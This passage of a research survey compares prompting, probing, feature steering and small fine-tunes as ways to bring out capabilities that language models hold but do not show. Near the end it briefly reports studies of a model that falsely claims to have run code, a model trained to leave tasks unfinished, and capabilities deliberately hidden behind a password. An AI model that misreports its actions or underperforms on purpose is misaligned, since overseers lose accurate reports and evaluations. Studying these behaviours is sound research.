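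Comparing two models that differ 40-fold in size can't show whether performance improves gradually or jumps at a threshold, or where that threshold would be. The Pythia family has several sizes in between, including 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. GSM8K is also a poor choice of task, because base models of this size and age solve very few of its problems under any prompt.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues chose layer 2 because autoencoders tend to find more interpretable features in early layers. Its relative depth is 0.33 in the small model and 0.06 in the large one, so the study provides no direct evidence about deep layers in either. After the transplant, the large model had 30 layers left in which to use the new features or repair any damage, while the small model had four. At a matching depth, around layer 11, the large model might have failed too.

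In Pythia-2.8B, randomly chosen features often raised the answer's probability more than the same number of top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. The result is still hard to explain, because they describe drawing the random features from the whole dictionary. Most of those should be inactive in both runs, so swapping them should change almost nothing.

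If the probability rises anyway, the cause may be the autoencoder's imperfect rebuilding of the activation. Passing the bare activation through the autoencoder without swapping anything would test this. (Elsewhere the paper describes the random features as ones that the worked examples had activated, which would make its own explanation more plausible.)

Using separate autoencoders adds to the doubt. Feature 17 in one dictionary may not represent the same thing as feature 17 in another, so copying values between them by feature number could push the activation in arbitrary directions. The paper does not make clear whether a single autoencoder encoded both runs for the transplant.

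The prompts also differ in ways besides reasoning. The worked-example prompt is much longer, shows what an answer looks like and ends in "A:", while the bare prompt, as described, contains only the problem. The copied features might therefore mainly signal that an answer comes next. Examples with answers but no steps would have been a fairer comparison. Inputs were also limited to 256 tokens, which three worked solutions and a new problem could exceed, and truncation might then have removed part of the problem.

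### Reasoning prompts in newer models

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) used two better-matched prompts. Both contained one solved example and the phrase "The answer is", but only one showed the steps. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 21 of 32 simple word problems when the example showed the steps and 10 when it didn't.

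The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from a run with written reasoning into a run where the model answered directly, at the position where the answer begins. Copying from single heads had little effect, but copying from a group of heads moved the output towards that of the run with reasoning. Activations from reasoning on a different problem helped less, and random activations did not reproduce the effect. Activations from the same problem may have helped more partly because the written reasoning often contains the answer.

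So activations from a reasoning prompt can change the output of a model with less than a fifth of Pythia-2.8B's parameters. Because Qwen2.5 is newer and had far more training, there could still be a threshold among Pythia models, but parameter count alone can't determine where it is.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a larger version of the Pythia study. The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models on GSM8K with prompts for a direct answer and for step-by-step reasoning. On training problems, they looked for autoencoder features whose activation differed between the two prompts and that improved the answers when raised. They then gave the direct prompt and raised between one and ten of these features only while the model produced its first token. To keep out the autoencoder's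 reconstruction errors, they added to the model's activation only the change produced by raising the features.

| Model | Layer changed | Relative depth | Direct prompt (accuracy, %) | Direct prompt, features raised | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19 of 28 | 0.68 | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29 of 36 | 0.81 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 of 34 | 0.85 | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
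| Gemma 3 12B | 31 of 48 | 0.65 | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 80 | 0.63 | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |

All six layers are in the deep half, and raising the features helped in every model, including the smallest. Any size threshold for this effect in current models is below 0.6 billion parameters. The prompt also made more difference than size within each family. In the Llama pair, step-by-step prompting added 55 points to the smaller model's score, while the larger model scored 22 points more than the smaller one when both used the direct prompt.

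Size made almost no difference between the two Qwen models under the step-by-step prompt, possibly because of a length limit. On GPQA Diamond, their step-by-step answers averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little spread, and both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A limit of about 512 tokens would produce this pattern if it cut off most answers. The same limit could have lowered the 4B model's score on GSM8K.

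Raising the features seems to work mainly by making the model write out its steps, which gives it more passes through the layers. The average answer from Qwen3 0.6B grew from 14 to 357 tokens. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely first tokens were numbers and symbols until raising the feature made "Let" the most likely. A small change in the deep half can therefore determine whether the model writes out its reasoning, but the deep layers don't necessarily do more work on each token.

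He and colleagues argue that the features reflect reasoning and not just its usual wording. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to use words such as "First" and "Next" but not to calculate activated its feature less than the direct prompt did. In Qwen3 4B, suppressing 25 such features under the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1%, even though the answers became slightly longer.

This makes it unlikely that the features control only length. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the feature's activity correlated only weakly with the type of prompt (0.14) and hardly at all with whether the answer was right. The feature may be able to switch on written reasoning even if prompts normally do so another way. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. When reasoning takes many forms but usually comes with the same few words, an autoencoder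 can capture those words and lose the rest, because its training favors sparse features.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoided the problem of mismatched dictionaries by using the same autoencoder for the direct and reasoning runs. In five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, they looked for features active at the answer position both when the model answered directly and after it had written out its reasoning. Removing these shared features from the direct run lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of random other features had almost no effect. Random features therefore had much less effect here than in the Pythia study.

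The effect was usually largest in middle-to-late layers. On a logic test, it peaked at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3 1.7B and layer 31 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Some of this may reflect how nearly finished the answer is at that depth.

Both sizes of Qwen3 relied on the shared features, but the pattern across layers differed. On the logic test, removing the features had the least effect about 44% of the way up the 1.7B model and 23% of the way up the 8B. The shared features accounted for 90% of the effect of removing all active features in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether a larger model gains more from being asked to reason.

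## Answers that a model holds but does not give

Amplifying a few features in Qwen3 0.6B helped it with maths about as much as a step-by-step prompt did. Other gaps between what a model holds and what it answers are harder to close by prompting. Prompts close part of them, mainly by getting the model to reason in writing or check a proposed answer. Researchers have closed much of the rest only by training the model or changing its activations directly, and some gaps remain.

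### Counting the letters in a word

Counting the p's in "apple" is hard for a language model because it receives words and pieces of words rather than letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied this task in the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models: Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B.

The test used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", with correct answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3. Each model's most probable next token counted as its answer. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts.

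For each letter, they then trained linear probes to read the count from every layer and tested the probes on words outside the training set. The table follows the "apple" prompt through Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. The accuracies are averages over many words and letters.

| Where | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Individual tokens, early layers | Probes read a letter's count within the token with over 90% accuracy |
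| Last token of the word | Probes read the count for the whole word with over 80% accuracy |
| Last token of the prompt | Probe accuracy stays below 80% |
| Last two layers | By the logit lens, the wrong answer pulls further ahead of the right one |
| Output | Usually "1", though the right answer is 2 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the model has the count early on and that a few late components suppress it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer widened the wrong answer's lead by about 4 percentage points. The last layer's attention added 9 points, and its feed-forward part added 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward part caused nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points.

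On this account, the capability is already present before the deep layers, which then mask it. This contradicts the idea that a good prompt draws out something stored in the deep layers.

The evidence for suppression is weaker than the paper suggests, though. The lens readings cover only prompts that the model got wrong, and they track

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer}).$$

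This difference must be positive at the last layer, because the model answers with its most probable token. In earlier layers the lens often gives almost no probability to any possible answer, as it did in the banned-word study. The difference therefore starts near zero and has to grow somewhere, probably late, even if the correct count was never ahead. Evidence of suppression would be "2" leading at some layer and then falling behind.

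The probes also have an easier task than the model, because a probe trained for "p" only has to detect p's, while the model has to determine from the prompt which letter to count. High probe scores therefore show that the model encodes spelling, but not that it has computed the answer.

Datta and colleagues also used activation patching. They changed the word or the letter in a prompt, for example from "apple" to "ada", and copied activations from the original run into the changed one. Copying attention outputs restored the original answer only slightly, usually by less than 5%, and the effect was scattered over many layers. Copying one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made the model favour the original answer less, by 10 to 15%, which fits the suppression account. (The paper places this head in the final layer but labels it layer 32, which is not the last layer of a 36-layer model.)

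The intervention pointed to components that may suppress the answer. The researchers did not switch those components off to see whether the model would then count correctly, so they did not recover any answers.

Neither larger models nor instruction tuning solved the problem. The instruction-tuned versions scored around 40%, mostly by alternating between "1" and "2". Their prompts consisted of a direct question and the start of the reply, such as "The number is", which tightly constrained the format. Having the model spell the word out first might work better, but the study allowed only a single pass.

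### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

With factual questions, researchers can put a probe and the model's own outputs through the same test. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one. They define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

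The score $S$ can come from the model's output probabilities or from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on activations ranks the answers clearly better than any score based on outputs.

The researchers used three output scores. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability of the token "True" when a different prompt shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on about 2,000 other questions and used the layer that worked best.

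The test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all instruction-tuned, and added the true answer if it was missing. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

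| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, but it scored even the best answer below 0.5, so a yes-or-no cutoff at 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

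The probe beat the best output score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average its $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. These two models are almost the same size, so something other than parameter count must explain most of that difference.

P(True) was the best output score every time, and it is the main reason Llama's gap is small. Changing the prompt from "answer this" to "is this answer right?" therefore recovers some of the hidden knowledge.

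Some facts seem almost impossible to get from a model by asking. For 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, yet the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one. The probe may have done this by luck in a few cases, particularly where the model produced only a handful of different wrong answers.

Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates. Most of the possible gain from 21.2% to 32.0% therefore required someone who already knew the answer to add it to the candidates.

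### What a few trained numbers can bring out

Training adjusts the weights directly, so it can bring out abilities that a model doesn't show when asked. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training at most 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share of the gap closed grows with the number of trained parameters along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which fits across the tasks, model sizes and model families in the study.

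Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went almost as low with mathematics. They leave each weight matrix $W$ frozen and add a correction to it:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the main directions in which $W$ already acts, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. Thirteen trained numbers can therefore change very many weights, but only in a few coordinated ways.

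Training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

The first gain may be only about 4 points, because elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Average accuracy on GSM8K and five harder problem sets rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2% with 196. Training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 55.2%.

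Thirteen numbers at two bytes each take up only 26 bytes, so here too nearly all of the skill must already have been in the frozen weights. The training probably added something more like a habit, such as reasoning for longer or setting out the answer properly.

Still, 26 bytes can hold a useful instruction. The sentence "Check each step as you go." has 26 characters, and someone who had never thought of checking would learn something from it. Reinforcement learning also tests the model on thousands of problems and keeps the adjustments that work. This could combine old skills in a new way, which one might reasonably call teaching. And if Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining, as Morris and colleagues consider possible, some of what the training brought out may be memory rather than a general ability to reason.

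One way to test this objection is to give the same small amount of training to a model that lacks what the training is supposed to bring out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this for behaviours. They used LoRA, a standard set of add-on weights, and trained only a random fraction of those weights.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, though only a large search had found prompts that trigger this. Training 5% of the add-on weights on examples of such claims produced 64% of the effect of training all the weights. For two behaviours that the same search had not found, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. When all the add-on weights were trained, the difference between the first behaviour and the other two disappeared.

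So a small update can distinguish a behaviour the model already had from one that training added, but only by comparison with a control and only within a certain range of update sizes. These updates were also much larger than 13 numbers. The method is fallible, too, since a model that Kane and colleagues had trained to leave tasks unfinished under certain system prompts was slow to show even that behaviour. Their study also concerned what models tend to do rather than what they can do. A comparable control for mathematics would be a model known to lack the skill, trained with the same 13 numbers.

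### Steering a base model into reasoning

Changing activations while the model runs leaves all of its weights untouched. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used this approach to ask what a "thinking" model, one trained to reason at length before answering, has learned that its base model lacks. Their method works as follows:

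1. They train a small sparse autoencoder on sentences from the thinking model's reasoning. It sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step.
2. For each kind of step, they train a vector that pushes the base model towards writing what the thinking model would write. They add it to the residual stream about 37% of the way up.
3. They run both models on the same text. If the two agree on the next token, they keep it. If not, the thinking model's activations determine which vector to add, and the steered base model writes the token.

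The table shows MATH500 accuracy from the paper's 2026 revision. The last column is the share of the gap between the base and thinking models that steering closed.

| Base model | Training of the thinking model | Base | Steered base | Thinking | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
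| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, while affecting only about 5 to 12% of their tokens. It closed only 11% of the gap for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply be bad at capturing what imitation adds.

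The choice of vector matters. In tests on the 1.5B and 32B models trained by reinforcement learning, picking a kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20 and 28%. Steering the base model in random directions made it perform worse than not steering it.

However, the title claims more than the experiment shows. The thinking model has to run alongside the steered model at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model can reason well by itself. The vectors are also trained. Each has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5B model, so even five contain several hundred times as many trained numbers as Morris and colleagues' smallest successful update. The objection that a small change may teach the model something new is therefore stronger here.

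The steered and unsteered base models had the same prompts, so the study doesn't show whether a better prompt could have closed the gap. It might have closed part of the gap, since a step-by-step prompt did better than raising features in five of the six models that He, Xiong and colleagues tested.

As with the function vectors, a signal added below the deep half was enough to improve the output.

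### Larger models hold more

Steering raised the 0.5B model's MATH500 score by 9 points and the 32B model's by 21, so steering had more to bring out in the larger base model. Morris and colleagues similarly found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked directly at how the information inside models changes with size. They trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard people find competition maths problems. They measured success by the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, and fitted it to model size $N$:

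$$1 - \text{correlation} = C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.89 as models got larger. Models also hold information about difficulty that they don't readily give, since earlier work found them poor at rating difficulty when asked.

The increase is real but slow. With the fitted $\alpha$ of 0.045, ten times as many parameters would reduce the shortfall by about a tenth, raising a correlation of 0.82 to about 0.84. Size explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the shortfall, so much of the difference between models has other causes. Wider models also give a probe more numbers to work with, which could raise its score even if the model represented difficulty no better. The link with size was even weaker on GSM8K, where the difficulty ratings came from language models' success rates rather than people's.

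The best probes were mostly in middle layers. The three with the highest scores, all from models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, were at layers 38, 61 and 74 of 80, so the depth at which this information is stored varies between models.

Lugoloobi and Russell also pushed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's activations in the "easy" direction, which improved its accuracy on MATH500. In one example, the model had repeated a single word until it reached its output limit, but it solved the problem when pushed. The direction therefore affects the output, though the benefit may come from preventing such failures rather than from better judgement of difficulty.

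Tests on facts give stronger evidence that larger models hold more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the original article. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

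However, the larger Gemma models often failed to give facts they had encoded. At the peak, this happened with 40% of all facts when the models answered directly, and 33% when they reasoned first. Adding parameters thus increased the number of encoded facts faster than it improved the models' access to them.

### How far prompts can go

The same study gives the clearest measure of what prompts can recover. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model answers each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. The questions test the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each direction. For example, one might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

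GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34% of them. The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would "know" only about 66% of the facts.

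Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Reasoning before answering helped much more. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has already encoded. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts.

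Prompting with the original passage drew out facts that a plain question did not, but a user who doesn't know the answer will rarely have the paragraph that leads up to it. Listing the possible answers helped with questions about the less familiar end of a fact. Most models did worse on these questions than on those about the more familiar end when answering freely, but not when the questions were multiple choice. Like P(True), though, a list only works if someone can include the right answer in the prompt.

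*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared prompting with other methods on models whose developers had hidden a capability behind a password. Without the password, fine-tuning recovered the capability best. Prompts that included worked examples or supplied the start of the reply worked reasonably well, but steering the activations did not work. Deliberately hidden capabilities may be harder to reach than ones that ordinary training has left unused, so this ranking may not apply elsewhere. For instance, steering worked much better for Venhoff and colleagues.

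Prompts alone therefore close only some of these gaps. Reasoning in writing recovers about half of the facts a model can't recall directly, while more exact wording recovers almost none. Some answers in Gekhman and colleagues' study never appeared in 1,000 attempts, and only a trained probe could pick them out, after someone had supplied them. For mathematical reasoning, the large gains came from training or steering, but nobody has compared the best available prompts with a 13-number update on the same model. For letter counting, neither a tighter answer format nor more parameters helped.

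## Prompt and model compared by their effect on answers

Nearly all studies that compare the effects of prompt and model on the same scale measure models' answers rather than what happens in their layers. Even a very large prompt effect in such a study is therefore not evidence that the prompt changed the deep layers in particular. These studies can test the last part of the original claim, that prompting does more than parameter count. They come closest to testing it when they use several sizes of one model family, which most of them don't do.

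### Uses for a plastic bottle

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave 12 models a standard creativity test that asks for uses of a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each model 100 times on each. Five added a strategy to the baseline request: an example, advice to think across domains such as art and survival, a ban on generic ideas, a request to think step by step, and a persona ("You are the most creative person on the planet"). Four others made only small changes, such as a new word order, spelling mistakes or a ban on titles and colons. An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5.

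They then split each response's score $Y$, for model $m$, prompt $p$ and run $r$, into parts:

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average is above or below it, and $\beta_p$ is the same for the prompt. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is the effect specific to that pair of model and prompt, and $\epsilon$ is the variation between repeated runs. Each part's share is its variance divided by the total variance.

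| Source of variation | Originality (%) | Number of ideas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94 | 51.25 |
| Prompt | 36.43 | 4.22 |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07 | 10.83 |
| Repeated runs | 10.56 | 33.70 |

Prompt and model therefore mattered about equally for originality. The prompt's tiny share of the variation in the number of ideas is less informative than it looks, because none of the prompts asked for a particular number. If half had asked for five ideas and half for fifty, the prompt would probably have explained most of that variation.

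The interaction measures how far a model's score with a particular prompt differs from the score expected by adding the model's and the prompt's separate effects. Grok 4.1 averaged 3.72 over all prompts, and the persona prompt scored 0.27 above the overall average, so without an interaction Grok would have scored 3.99 with the persona, but it scored 4.39. Llama 3.3 70B would have scored 3.72 with the persona, but it scored 3.51.

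### Different winners from the same data

The shares depend heavily on which models and prompts the researchers include. A few of the average originality scores from Haase and colleagues are enough to show this:

| Model | Baseline | New order | Misspelt | Across domains | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.03 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.34 |
| Grok 4.1 | 3.52 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 4.11 | 4.39 |
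| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.39 | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.65 | 3.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.51 | 4.01 | 4.26 |
| GPT 5.1 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.58 | 4.06 | 4.25 |

Now take three models and three prompts at a time and work out the shares from these averages, ignoring the variation between runs:

| Models | Prompts | Model share | Prompt share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Grok, Llama | Baseline, across domains, persona | 61% | 26% | 13% |
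| Gemini, Grok, Llama | Baseline, new order, misspelt | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude, GPT, Grok | Baseline, across domains, persona | 1% | 97% | 2% |

In the second row, the models average 4.01, 3.55 and 3.39, while the three prompts all average between 3.61 and 3.69. In the third row, the models are nearly equal (3.92, 3.98 and 4.01) and the prompts are far apart (3.55, 4.06 and 4.30). The rows differ only in which models and prompts they compare.

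So the share of variance attributed to prompting depends on which prompts count as acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, calls that definition "a substantive decision, not a technical one". *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a narrow definition, requiring all variants to keep the same task, answer format and level of reasoning. That rule would exclude the request to think step by step, and perhaps the persona and the ban on generic ideas too. If only the four small changes remained, the prompt would account for a much smaller share of the variance.

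In other samples, the model has had more effect than the prompt. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) used 58 prompts to get scores from six models and compared the scores with a reference standard. The choice of model usually mattered more, although a few prompts did much better than the rest in Llama 4 Scout and Magistral. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) used three broad types of prompt and also found that prompts, including their interaction with the model, explained little compared with other sources of variation.

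### Model choice is not parameter count

Haase and colleagues acknowledge that their model factor combines architecture, training data, later training, default settings and the way each provider runs its model, so a large share for "model" doesn't show that size matters. They give no parameter count for half of the 12 models.

Size had little effect among the six models with known sizes. Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, averaged 3.44 for originality, and Qwen 3, with 235 billion, averaged 3.52. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 has the same number of parameters as the ordinary one but scored 3.64. Different training at the same size made slightly more difference than a nearly twentyfold increase in size between two families. Moving from the baseline to the persona prompt raised the average over all models by 0.40. On this one task, the prompt seems to have had more effect than parameter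 count, though the size comparison covers only six models from five developers.

Size doesn't explain which models responded to the persona either. The persona added 0.54 to the score of Gemma 3 27B, but only 0.12 to Llama 3.3 70B and 0.11 to the ordinary Qwen 3 235B. Haase and colleagues conclude that the persona reveals latent creative capacity only in models capable of role-play. They describe Llama as one of the smaller models that didn't benefit, but Gemma, which did, is less than half Llama's size.

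Part of the persona prompt's gain in originality may come from the model leaving out its weaker ideas. The prompt reduced the average number of ideas from 58 to 20, and listing only the better ones would raise average originality without making the model more inventive. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the advice to think across domains raised originality by almost the same amount (0.39) and left the number of ideas nearly unchanged.

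Tighter prompts didn't consistently do better either. Banning generic ideas raised originality by 0.32, but banning titles and colons raised it by only 0.02 and made the models repeat more of the same ideas. Advice to think across domains, which widened the task, worked better than either ban.

### Variation within a single model

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) compared the effects of the prompt and the question within each of 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and recorded a logit for the next token, by default the letter of the correct answer. They then used a regression to divide the variation in that logit between template and question. The template explained more of it in every model except GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the two smallest of the three GPT-2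 models.

Even if the wording around a question affects the logits more than the question itself does, the model's answer may stay the same. Suppose one template gives "A" a logit of 14 and "B" a logit of 12, while another gives them 8 and 6. Both logits differ by 6 points between the templates, but the model prefers A each time.

The templates make such shifts likely. Some end in "Answer:", after which a letter is the obvious next token. At least four stop right after the last option, much like Pecher and colleagues' bare prompts, and three end by asking for A, B, C or D. Much of the template's share could therefore reflect whether the next token is an answer at all. The two exceptions don't establish a size threshold, since Pythia-410M follows the general pattern and is not much larger than GPT-2 medium.

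In their one test inside the models, Liu and Chu patched activations from a run with one wording into a run with another. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in the log-probability of the correct answer fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they patched a quarter of the way up, 1.06 halfway up and 0.73 three-quarters of the way up. The smaller differences higher up are not evidence that the deep layers cause the sensitivity to wording, because an activation copied from further up includes the effects of the earlier layers and leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can diverge again.

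Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made a similar division for right and wrong answers. They changed benchmark questions in ways that should keep their meaning, for example with typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, personas or paraphrases. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance for one model is

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\text{items}}\big(\text{average over wordings}\big)}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\text{Average}_{\text{items}}\big(\text{variance over wordings}\big)}_{\text{prompt part}}.$$

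Two models can both score 50% but have different sources of variance in whether their answers are correct. If a model gets the same half of the questions right under every wording, all of the variance comes from differences between questions. All of it comes from differences between prompts if the model gets every question right under half of the wordings and none right under the rest.

The prompt accounted for about half of the total in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These are upper limits, because each combination had only one run and the prompt's share therefore includes any random variation. They also don't directly measure the effect of parameter count, since the division is within each model.

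The accuracies behind them are more useful, because they cover several sizes of the same families. These are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model (accuracy, %) | Original prompts | Typos | Quotation marks around the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 |
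| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 57.6 | 54.2 |

Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy by 5.8 points. Typos lowered the 32B model's accuracy by 7.5 points, to below that of the 4B model on clean prompts. In Llama, size affected accuracy more than typos did. The typos were heavy, with a 50% chance of affecting each word, and the comparison doesn't measure how much a good prompt can raise accuracy.

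The scoring method may account for some of the largest drops. The models had to put their answer inside a particular tag, and the scoring program read only the text in that tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below chance, when the prompt contained solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Many of its responses probably contained no answer the program could read.

Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't remove the problem. Typos lowered the score of even GPT-5, one of the strongest models, by 9.3 points at its minimal reasoning setting. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, although a swap between two adjacent models counts as a change in ranking.

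### Short answers from large models

Putting quotation marks around the prompt was enough to make Qwen3 8B do worse than Qwen3 4B. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports a reversal in favour of the larger models. It tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models of up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models of at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points. The larger models did better on 48.1% of the problems.

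The paper then tested three prompts on those 115 problems, using three small models and four large ones. The standard prompt set no length limit. The brief prompt asked for a short solution, for example one under 50 words, and the direct prompt asked for only the answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Brief | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 84.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Large models | 40.2 | 66.5 | 61.7 |
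| Small models' lead | 44.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |

Brevity raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points, but overall the small models stayed ahead. The order reversed on only two of the benchmarks, which supplied 24 of the 115 problems:

| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, standard | Small models' lead, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
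| MMLU-STEM (science and maths) | 11 | 27.3 | -15.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | -7.7 |

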